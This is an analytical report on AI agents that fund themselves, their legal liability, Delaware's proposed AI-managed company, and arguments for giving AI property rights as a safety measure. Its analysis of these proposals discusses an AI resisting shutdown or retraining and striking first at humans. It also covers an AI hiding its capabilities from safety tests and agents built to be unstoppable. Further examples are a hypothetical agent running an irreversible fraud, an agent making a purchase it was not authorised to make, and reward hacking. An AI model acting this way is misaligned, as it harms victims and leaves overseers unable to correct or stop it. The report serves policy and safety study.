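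Andon Labs also created Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with more money on average than the one person who took the test. But every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. A company with many agents might tolerate such runs if the average were good, but a single one would bankrupt an independent agent, which has only its own money.

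All these models are far behind those of late 2026, so the trials mainly show which mistakes can ruin a business, not how often a current agent would make them. Anthropic also gave the shop's agent premises, starting money and a building full of curious customers, advantages that an independent agent would lack.

### Agents said to support themselves

The best-known agent with its own fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Its money came from gifts and speculation. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year, someone else created a meme coin (a token with no use beyond trading) called GOAT and put some in the chatbot's wallet. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, and Marino and Juels report that its holding came to be worth more than $1 million.

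Truth Terminal's holding was worth $1 million at the market price, enough to pay for decades of computing, but selling much of it at once would have lowered that price. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, also stayed closely involved in its posts and finances, so it doesn't meet the test of an agent whose money nobody else can spend.

Spore.fun, which also began in 2024, did more to keep people away from the money. Its agents ran in sealed hardware that was meant to keep people from getting their keys, and they competed to survive and produce successors. People still designed the contest and its rules. The agents raised money by issuing tokens, so they too depended on speculators.

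Qu and colleagues observe that most such agents have a single source of income, usually meme coins, which leaves them exposed if a platform changes its policy. These agents are also weak proof that AI can earn a living, because people mostly buy meme coins to resell them for more, not to use them as they would a translation. Speculators can support a few famous chatbots, but thousands of chatbots would be competing for the same speculators.

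Some agents now try to sell services instead. In September 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, received an email from an agent that described itself as about 12 days old and asked for paid freelance work to cover the cost of running its model. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) recounts contacting the agent, called Pip, and commissioning an article. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about a dollar an hour for one inexpensive model, MiniMax M2.5. At that rate, $8 would run an agent for about eight hours.

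The sale shows that an agent can find a customer and complete a job. But Bronsdon was paying for the novelty of an AI agent's account of itself, which will wear off as more agents send such emails. *Dan, stop encouraging it* (2026), from Things That Caught My Attention, already describes these pitches to freelancers and journalists as spam.

Ordinary online publishing might offer a steadier income. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. Running an agent for a week at a dollar an hour costs $168, so this one would have made $32 if it had no other costs. They note that few tests of agents measure revenue and costs together, which makes claims about earnings hard to interpret. None of these cases shows an agent covering all its costs for months by selling useful work to ordinary customers.

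### When the owner stops paying

A sponsored agent stops if its owner loses interest, the payment card expires or the company closes, even if nobody decides to shut it down. A self-funding agent keeps running unless somebody stops it, which matters most for agents that nobody is watching.

Customers can still stop such an agent by taking their business elsewhere, but even a modest profit lets it build up savings that delay the effect. If all the translation agent's customers left on its first day, its $500 would pay for the $20-a-day server for 25 days. After a year of making $18 a day in profit, it would have $7,070 and could keep the server for almost another year without selling anything.

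The owner would then need some other way to stop it. Under Wang's AESP, the manager could freeze the agent's payments, and the agent would stop when its server bill came due, even if its business was doing well. An agent can therefore pay for itself and still be under human control. A self-funding agent is dangerous when nobody else holds its key and it can keep running after one host shuts it down.

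Allen and colleagues include "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of merging AI agents with cryptocurrency and decentralised systems. They call for research into which of these threats are realistic, and don't say such agents are imminent. Marino and Juels illustrate the concern with an operator who tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Because nobody can normally alter such a contract or reverse its payments, the scheme could keep taking victims' money even after investigators discovered the fraud.

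They add that people can sometimes intervene where cryptocurrency meets the rest of the economy. Exchanges can check their customers' identities, companies that store keys for their users can block access, and stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens. They consider these controls useful but imperfect, because some exchanges and issuers enforce the rules poorly. They also suggest measures such as testing models' blockchain abilities before release, building kill switches into the contracts that agents create, and adapting fraud-detection systems to detect agents.

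Ari Juels co-wrote one of the two papers and co-edited the other, so they are not independent warnings. Their argument is also stronger for contracts than for agents. A smart contract runs on thousands of computers whose operators have no particular interest in it. The translation agent needs a particular company to rent it a server, access to a capable model, and customers who want leases translated. It might replace any one of these, but whoever provides it can refuse. "Unstoppable" is too strong a word for any agent described so far. "Hard for its owner to stop" is more accurate, and that is still worrying if nobody else knows the agent needs to be stopped.

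### How near such agents are

Self-sovereign agents are AI agents that pay for themselves and that no single party can easily shut down. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues called them a "near-term possibility". Hyperdimensional predicts only that agents paying their own computing bills will exist "sooner or later". Sceptics doubt that agents can earn enough, that platforms will let them trade, and that hosts will keep them running.

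Qu and colleagues accepted the first doubt for the time being, citing the 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index and the tendency of small errors to build up over long tasks. But they replied that an agent doesn't have to be good at everything or work all the time, since a profit in one narrow trade would be enough. That reply looks much stronger now than it did in April. An agent that can pass two fifths of a broad mix of freelance projects can probably find some trade where it passes most of them. Language models were good at translating ordinary documents well before 2026, so producing 14 acceptable translations a day would be the easy part for the translation agent.

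Finding 14 customers a day would be harder. Other agents do not yet spend much. Hodge's highest estimate is that agents have spent $1.9 million through x402 since May 2025, which would cover a year's costs for only about 120 translation agents. For now, most customers would have to be people and companies, and the agent would usually reach them through a marketplace, an app store or email.

This makes the second doubt more serious. Platforms can suspend accounts, limit access and change their rules, and some retailers already bar AI agents. Qu and colleagues see this as a reason for self-sovereignty, because an agent that relies less on any one platform is a safer investment for its developer. They are right about money, since a marketplace can't confiscate what is in the agent's wallet. But an agent that loses its account still loses the customers and good reviews that came with it.

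Qu and colleagues reply that central control over hosts affects "prevalence, not existence". Cloud companies and governments can make independent agents rare, but somebody will still run one. That is probably true, but a few surviving agents don't make an agent economy. Qu and colleagues answer that rare things can still do great damage, as early computer viruses did. This is a good reason to prepare for dangerous agents, but it doesn't suggest that many independent agents will make a living selling translations.

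Agents' dependence on AI companies has weakened more than their dependence on hosts. An agent that runs on a closed model needs the developer's continued permission, but agents can also run on models that anyone may download. One of these, Kimi 3.1 Pro, passes 43.4% of the tasks on Snorkel AI's benchmark, only 2.5 percentage points behind the leader. Frontier AI companies therefore could not prevent self-funding agents by refusing to serve them.

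A developer might give up an agent's profits to protect it from platforms. Qu and colleagues suggest that some people will also release independent agents as experiments, much as Satoshi Nakamoto released Bitcoin. Judging by Spore.fun, somebody probably will. But a developer can build an agent that survives a suspended account without giving away the key to its wallet. The developer could keep the key, collect the $18 a day and switch the agent off if it started losing money or breaking the law.

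Models from late 2026 make it plausible for AI agents to pay for themselves in narrow kinds of digital work, although nobody has clearly demonstrated this over a long period. These models do much less to make independent agents likely. Most of the first agents to cover their own costs will probably have owners, because people have a reason to own an agent that makes a profit.

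## Who is legally responsible for an agent's dealings

The owner of a profitable agent keeps its earnings and, under current law, usually has to pay for its mistakes too. Software has no legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Courts therefore look for a person or company to hold responsible, which could be the user who gave the agent a task, the business that deployed it or the developer that built it.

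Responsibility for contracts is fairly simple. Under a uniform law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person looked at the terms. The contract binds whoever was using the software. If the translation company's agent agrees to translate a lease for $3, the company owes the customer a translation.

Blaming the software is a poor defence. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention this case and that of an entrepreneur who, without being sued, honoured the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted.

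Singapore's government takes the same position in its January 2026 framework for AI agents. Companies can choose whether to follow its advice, such as deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval, but they are legally accountable for what their agents do either way.

It can still be unclear which company should pay. If the translation agent misreads a lease because of a flaw in its AI model, the customer will probably sue the translation company, which may then try to recover the money from the model's developer. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that one member of Congress has drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers directly.

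### How agency law fits software

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as estate agents and purchasing managers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. Under that definition, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. An AI system therefore can't be an agent in this sense, and the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. But a court could apply the rules to AI systems by analogy.

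An agent has actual authority to do what its principal has told it to do and whatever the principal would reasonably expect that to include. In 2025 a newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31, although he had authorised only a search. Vague goals are harder to interpret. In an example that Kolt discusses, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment, without saying whether it may hire other agents or when it should report back.

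Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent is allowed to act. Suppose the translation company has told its agent to ask before spending more than $20, but the agent orders a $900 glossary licence from a publisher without asking. If the company had told its suppliers that the agent handles its purchases, the publisher could reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to place the order, and the company would have to pay. If the publisher had seen a signed credential showing the $20 limit, it couldn't claim to have been misled.

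The analogy fails when the company gave the publisher no reason to trust the agent. The company may then owe nothing. A human agent who falsely claimed authority would be personally liable to the publisher, but software can't be, so the publisher bears the loss.

The duty of loyalty also fits AI agents poorly. Human agents must put their principal's interests first and can't take secret commissions. Suppose the developer of a purchasing agent takes a commission from a glossary publisher and trains the agent to prefer its products. The agent has no legal duty to refuse, so the user would have to show that the developer owed them a duty. Desai and Riedl find that duties of loyalty and rules about conflicts of interest are missing from computer science, where an ideal agent maximises a performance measure. They want developers to include these duties in the training that aligns models with human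 values.

Principals usually control human agents through pay, supervision and penalties. Kolt doubts these methods will work well on software that makes decisions people can't interpret, at a speed and scale they can't match. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents' activities visible and assign liability for them.

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic because they don't think anyone should discipline software like an employee. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look for engineering solutions. One solution is the application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another. A shop's API can reject any order above a set limit, which prevents the loss instead of punishing someone for it later.

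A hard limit is better than a lawsuit, and Wang's AESP depends on the same idea. But an API can't determine who should pay when an agent makes a bad purchase within its limits. Agency law is also little help if the agent has no principal, because no one has given it authority and it has no one to be loyal to.

### An agent too poor to pay

Suppose the law did allow customers to sue the independent translation agent, which has $500. The agent agrees to translate a commercial lease, and there is a 1% chance that it will mistranslate the tenant's right to leave early and cost the customer $10,000. A $20 check by a specialist would prevent the mistake. The check is well worth buying because it avoids an expected loss of 1% × $10,000 = $100.

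But the agent can't lose more than it has. Skipping the check costs it only 1% × $500 = $5 on average, so if it cares only about its balance, it will save the $20 and take the risk. Such an agent takes a precaution only if

p × min(W, H) > c

where p is the chance of harm that the precaution removes, W is what the agent has at stake, H is the harm and c is the cost of the precaution. For the lease, W has to be more than $20 ÷ 0.01 = $2,000.

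Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it affects poor people and thinly funded companies too. The $2,000 figure assumes that customers always discover the mistake and win in court. If only half of them do, the agent needs more than $4,000 at stake. Rare disasters require much more. A 0.01% chance of causing $1 million in harm also has an expected cost of $100, but an agent would need more than $200,000 at stake before it would spend $20 to prevent the harm.

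An agent can also lose its future profits. The translation agent makes $18 a day in profit, so 84 days of profit would make up the $1,500 it lacks. But, as with loans secured by reputation, this fails if the agent can easily start again under a new identity.

All of this assumes that the agent acts to protect its money. A language model might ignore the risk to its balance, or buy the check without any financial reason to. The person who writes its instructions is more likely to respond to the risk of losing money, which is a good reason to put that person's money at risk too.

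### Bonds, insurance and owners

The agent could post a bond, a sum it forfeits if it causes harm. With its own $500 also at stake, a bond of just over $1,500 would be enough to make it buy the check. But if something still went wrong, the customer would recover only about $2,000 of the $10,000 loss. Full compensation would require a bond of $9,500.

Bonds are also awkward to manage. A tenant might not discover a mistake in a lease for two years, so the money would have to stay locked up for at least that long. If one bond covered hundreds of leases, the bond would give the agent little reason to be careful once a customer's claim was about to use up the money.

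Insurance can provide full compensation without locking up $10,000. An insurer would expect to pay out $100 for each unchecked lease and nothing for a checked one, so it could offer a discount of up to $100 to agents that buy the $20 check. But if it charged every agent the same premium, insurance would make the agent even less careful, because the agent would no longer risk its own $500.

A poor agent also has little reason to buy insurance. Insuring an unchecked lease would cost at least $100, while the agent risks an average loss of only $5. The law would have to make insurance compulsory, as it does for drivers. Insurers would also need to estimate the risk, which is hard when thousands of agents run on the same model and could all make the same mistake at once.

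Making the owner liable is simpler if the owner has money. An owner with $50,000 faces an expected loss of $100 from an unchecked lease and will buy the check. Under ordinary negligence law, the customer might have to prove that skipping the check was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, which is especially useful when nobody can explain why the agent made its decision. But careful owners also have to pay, so some useful agents might never reach the market.

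The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and imposes a form of strict liability on manufacturers. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries and damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses such as the cost of a mistranslated lease.

The table compares four ways of assigning responsibility, assuming that the agent has $500.

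| Option | Who pays for the $10,000 mistake | Is there a reason to buy the $20 check? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attribution to the principal | The principal | Yes, if the principal has more than $2,000 to lose | The principal may be poor, dead or impossible to find |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The insurer | Yes, if checking lowers the premium | Insurers may be unable to price the risk |
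| A limited legal entity | The entity, up to what it has | Only if it has more than $2,000 | The owner may leave it short of money |
| Full personhood | The agent, up to $500 | No | Nobody has to cover the other $9,500 |

### A company with no people in it

A limited liability company can own property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners (its "members") usually don't have to pay its debts. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how software might use such a company:

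1. A person forms a company and becomes its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person leaves, so the company has no members.
4. The company continues to exist and own its property, and the program decides what to do with it.

The program would still not be a legal person, but it would get most of the practical benefits of legal personhood. The third step is the hardest to defend. Many laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time, though Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement could override this rule. In 2018 the lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that these laws are written throughout for companies with members, so courts wouldn't interpret them as permitting a company that permanently has none.

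Both arguments are plausible, and no court appears to have settled the question. John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, mention the essay and argue for a new type of company that an AI agent would manage.

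### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, and test it in a supervised 30-month programme. Other states may well copy Delaware's company law, since nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500.

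An AI agent would legally be only the manager of the AIC, which could do any lawful business except banking. The AIC would own the property and be the party that people sue.

Every AIC must have exactly one member. Only an organisation formed under Delaware law can apply to the test programme, but an individual could set up an ordinary Delaware company and apply through it. A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, decides whom to admit. Applicants must swear that they can shut the agent down, so the translation company could apply but the developer of an agent that nobody can stop could not.

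The draft also rules out Bayern's empty company. An AIC that loses its member must close, and its operating agreement can't change this. If an individual did become the member and then died, the AIC would have to wind up its business instead of continuing to trade like the dead trader's agent. One AIC can't own another, but the draft doesn't expressly prevent an AIC from owning the ordinary company that owns it, which would leave both companies without a human owner.

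#### Who pays

The AIC alone is responsible for its debts. The owner is not liable for what the AIC does as long as it was "adequately capitalized" at the time. The owner loses this protection if they used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or knew or should have known that it was doing business outside its stated purpose.

To be adequately capitalised, an AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its type of business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, but the draft doesn't give a figure. Insurance is optional.

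If the minimum were $500, an AIC that translated leases would have the same reason as the independent agent to skip the $20 check. At $5,000, it would have enough at stake to buy the check, but a customer who lost $10,000 might still recover only half. The requirement that an AIC have enough capital for its business could help if officials interpret it strictly.

Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, another law professor, questions whether the new form would really protect owners. The draft gives one reason to doubt it. Owners must add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the minimum capital is $5,000, and an AIC with slightly more than that in cash loses a $10,000 lawsuit. It would then need more than $15,000 to be adequately capitalised again, so the owner might have to add about $10,000,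 the full amount of the claim. But the draft also makes the AIC, not its owners, responsible for its debts, so a court would have to decide which provision prevails.

Some provisions favour people who sue. The AIC is presumed to know whatever its agent knows or could derive from its training, and the agent is presumed to have intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second presumption avoids argument about whether software can intend anything.

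Others favour the owner. The owner can withdraw profits as long as enough capital remains. At $18 a day, the translation business would earn $6,570 a year, and the owner could take all of it. If the AIC closed with nothing left before a customer discovered a mistake, the customer could recover from the owner only what the owner had received after the AIC was dissolved. The AIC must also reimburse its owner for most legal claims against the owner, which could use up money that the AIC's victims need.

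During the test, AICs may do business only with other organisations. The translation AIC could work for a property firm but not for an individual tenant. It would have to tell each customer about the owner's protection and the test's end date. This disclosure wouldn't help a tenant who relied on the property firm's copy of the translation.

#### Where the proposal stands

No legislator has yet introduced the draft bill, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects it to be introduced in 2027. The bill would need three fifths of the votes in each house because it imposes a tax of $1,000 a year for each AIC.

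Delaware's plan has also attracted opposition in Washington. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked the state's governor for documents about it and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) also reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the protection for owners too generous.

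The plan's supporters stand to gain from it. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the programme, and Patibanda-Sanchez has told the state's AI Commission that a new type of company would increase Delaware's revenue. About a third of that revenue already comes from taxes and fees on companies.

### Full personhood and the laws against it

Full personhood would go much further than Delaware's plan. The agent would own its money and be liable for its debts, with no member to take the profits or add capital. Legal scholars considered the idea long before language models existed. In a 1992 article that Kolt calls seminal, Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and suggested that insurance could cover losses it could not repay.

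In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing this, partly because it could let manufacturers avoid responsibility. The Commission did not adopt the idea.

An AI agent would also be an unusually difficult legal person to sue. A court can order a bank to hand over a debtor's money, but it can't get the key to an agent's wallet out of a sealed processor, although it could ask a stablecoin issuer to freeze the balance. An agent can also be copied, so if a court ruled against one copy, another with a different wallet could take over its customers. Some writers support rights for AI as a way to keep peace between people and AI systems, which has little to do with compensating victims.

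Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would do the same and also prevent AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's officer or manager. A law like Ohio's bill would block Delaware's plan, but a law that only denies personhood to AI wouldn't, because the legal person in Delaware's plan is the company.

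A narrower restriction in Delaware has made nonhuman entities, including AI agents, ineligible for licences as nurses or physicians since April 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Applicants to the AIC programme could ask for exemptions from licensing rules, but the agency that enforces a rule can refuse.

### Someone to sue

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that an AIC would give the law "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee behind the proposal, told its members that AI agents already make transactions in which no party is clearly accountable if something goes wrong. Critics reply that the people who profit from the agents would escape liability. Which side is right depends mostly on whom victims could have sued without the AIC.

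If a wealthy company runs an agent directly, customers can already sue that company, as Air Canada's passenger did. If the company moved the agent into an AIC, customers could sue the AIC but might no longer be able to collect from the company. They would probably be worse off unless the AIC had plenty of capital or insurance.

The AIC could be an improvement if the owner would otherwise have put the agent in an ordinary limited liability company with $500. Such companies generally have no fixed minimum capital, and they don't have to warn customers that software is in charge. An AI agent already manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, so agents can manage businesses without a new type of company.

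Agents with no identifiable owner are the hardest case. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that without a legal home in the United States, agents will move offshore and onto anonymous systems. Some honest businesses might prefer Delaware, but a person who released an agent anonymously to avoid responsibility would be unlikely to apply to a programme that requires a named owner, capital and an off switch. The AIC would therefore mostly cover agents that already have an identifiable owner.

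It would also do less to make AI companies visible than its supporters suggest. Regulators could inspect an AIC's records, but under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not apply to the records they collect. A customer or journalist might not learn that an AIC had been making the same mistake for months.

Supporters can point out that limited liability already protects the owners of ordinary companies, and that without it many people would never risk starting a business. But human managers and employees can be personally liable for harm they cause, and can lose their jobs or go to prison. An AI manager faces none of these penalties, so if the law also protects the owner, there may be no person with a strong reason to prevent harm. The draft leaves owners liable for their own conduct and doesn't protect outside developers, but a victim would have to show that one of them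 had done something wrong.

A separate company for an agent makes more sense as an extra source of compensation than as a replacement for the owner's liability. The law could require the company to pay first, then an insurer, and then the owner, up to a limit based on the harm the company's business could cause. A small owner could buy $10,000 of cover without risking their house, and would have a reason to pay for the $20 check if it lowered the premium.

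## Whether property rights for AI would make people safer

Compensating victims is one reason to let AI systems own things, and safety may be another. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that capable AI systems would be less likely to attack people if they could make contracts, hold property and sue. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long-term plans, rather than far less capable systems such as an agent that only translates leases.

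They expect such systems to be misaligned, meaning their goals would conflict at least partly with what people want. Developers shape an AI's goals indirectly, by rewarding its behaviour, so it may learn a goal that only partly matches the intended one. In one experiment, an AI playing a boat-racing video game earned points for hitting targets, and it circled a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

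### Why each side would strike first

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that built it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company gains by switching it off or retraining it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and the police and courts would side with the company. Salib and Goldstein count shutting down or retraining an AI as a human attack. Either side could retaliate after a limited attack, so they assume that anyone who attacks will try to defeat the other side permanently.

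Their payoffs are:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

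The numbers are illustrative, but their order reflects four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of the resources at stake, attacking is better than defending, and a war in which both sides attack is the most destructive. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

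Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only under some payoffs. In one example, a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000. People make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 of this and they get 3,500. The AI accepts because rebelling would bring it only 1,000, and people prefer this arrangement to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. If the attack were worth only 3,999, no division would work, because the AI would still need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000.

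### What trade changes

Salib and Goldstein propose that people and AI make ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to use for its own goals. A contract not to attack each other wouldn't be enough, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

In one model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. Without courts, a cheat would get 5 and the victim nothing, so neither side would trade. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, and both sides do better by keeping their word. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring.

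| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

An AI needs property rights so that nobody can confiscate what it earns, and the right to sue so that nobody can threaten to damage it unless it accepts a bad deal. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems broad privacy rights or the right to copy or improve themselves, and they take no firm position on political rights such as voting.

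Trade doesn't remove the danger completely. If one side expects an attack, it still does better to attack (1,000) than to trade (0). Suppose a side believes that the other will trade with probability q, and that trade is worth V in total. It should trade only if

qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

q must be above 99.9% if V is 5,001, above 50% if V is 6,000, and above about 17% if V is 10,000. So unless the two sides trust each other almost completely, trade has to be worth much more than a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, before AI is dangerous, partly to build this trust. Because people would be giving up profits they could have kept, granting the rights would be more convincing than a promise.

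Trade also prevents an attack only if later gains count almost as much as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. With one exchange a day, a 20% chance each year that trade would end for good would be enough to make attacking the better choice. Larger gains from each exchange would allow for a larger discount.

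A known end date would be worse still. In the three-round game in the paper's appendix, each side earns 12 by trading throughout, while an attacker gets 10 in total, even if it waits until the last round, when it has already earned 8 from trade. If it could keep that 8, a last-round attack would bring it 18. Each side would expect this and attack earlier, so trade would never begin. Salib and Goldstein recognise that trade keeps the peace only if neither side knows when it will end.

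Their argument therefore depends on several conditions:

- People can keep offering the AI something it values, with no foreseeable end.
- Courts enforce an AI's contracts, even against the company that made it.
- Money or resources can advance the AI's goals. It might want more computing, for example, but not human suffering or sole control of the world.
- The AI is hard to control but could still lose something by fighting.
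- The AI weighs costs and benefits rationally, and people and AI systems each act as a single player.

Some evidence from human affairs suggests that trade promotes peace. A review that Salib and Goldstein cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But countries that trade usually keep needing each other's workers and customers, which may not be true of AIs and humans.

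### When people have little left to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could give an AI a reason to trade with people even if it could do their work better. Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power to look for primes.

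Property rights for AI would make people safer only if the AI is short of something that people don't need to live, such as advanced chips. People do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were the scarce resource, the AI would do better to take it all and "let humans starve in the dark".

In the podcast interview *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan (2025) raised two further problems. Comparative advantage guarantees that people are worth hiring at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. It might also be harder for an AI to explain a task than to do it. Salib agreed that both could happen, and that the two sides would probably fight now if they could predict when trade would stop being worthwhile. Asked how worried people should be about an early war, he answered "medium worried".

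*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this objection. In the model, if an AI doesn't care about people and they can't harm it, it will give them at most the share of its output that it would lose without them. If it could produce 95% as much alone, they would get at most 5% of all resources.

Whether 5% is enough depends on how productive AI makes those resources. Mohseni measures people's welfare as

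1 − e^(−sx)

where x is their share of resources and s is the productivity of those resources in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so they are as well off as before when sx = 1. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need a tenth of them, and 5% leaves them worse off. If it makes them thirty times as productive, people need only 3.3%, and both sides can gain, provided that 5% is also enough to keep people working. Once the AI can produce just as much alone, no share can satisfy both sides.

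People might not even get the full 5%. A strong bargainer would offer them only enough to keep them working, and if several groups could do the same work, they would undercut one another. Mohseni points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it improves. Rapid progress on the Remote Labor Index makes that assumption look reasonable for digital work, though physical work may take longer. Mohseni's standard is also stricter than Salib and Goldstein's. It requires people to be better off than they were before AI, but people could become poorer than that and still live in peace.

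Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) suggests giving self-ownership and contract rights to AI agents that ask for autonomy. An AI that no longer needs people might leave them alone, and Barnett has argued that it also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. But an AI with open-ended goals would also want land and energy, and it could get them legally by outbidding people.

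### Whether AI would buy power

An AI could also spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or research to make itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if an AI used those rights to become so powerful that it no longer had anything to fear from people or to gain from trading with them.

One proposal is to attach duties to the rights. An AI with savings can be fined for breaking the law, whereas one that expects people to delete it has nothing to lose. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons and political influence, and could require them to record how they use computing power. Fines would depend on how far an offence had helped the AI escape control, since the offence might not yet have harmed anyone. People could also build defences, such as a system that would cripple the production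 of advanced chips in an emergency.

These duties work only if people can detect violations. Mohseni finds that a highly capable AI, even a well-aligned one, may have a reason to hide its abilities if people would halt any AI they knew to be that capable. Inspectors would then learn little from an AI passing a safety test.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that, at worst, rights delay a war that would otherwise start at once, because in their model an AI that people can't reliably control will almost certainly attack if it has no rights. But if companies could keep such an AI under control for another ten years, giving it an income might create the danger that rights are supposed to prevent. They reply that an AI that needs only money to become dangerous was never really under control, because it could persuade people to fund it or copy itself across the internet. That may be true of some systems,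 but an AI would find it much harder to raise a billion dollars by persuasion than to spend a billion dollars it already had.

Greater AI power would change the terms of peace too. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what remains. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and both prefer a peaceful split that gives each more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, it can expect 76% from a war and people can expect 4%. Both sides still prefer peace, but people might have to accept little more than 4%.

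*How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that people would still elect representatives and regulate AI. Money does not directly buy this advantage, which protects people as long as wealthy AI systems can't gain too much influence over governments. The ban on buying political influence is therefore very important to Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

### Whether people would keep their promises

An AI would also have to trust people. Storing the AI's key in sealed hardware could stop its owner from taking its money, but couldn't make a customer provide computing time they owed the AI. Filan asked whether a good reputation might be enough to keep both sides honest. Salib replied that reputation works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, and that strangers making large deals need courts as well.

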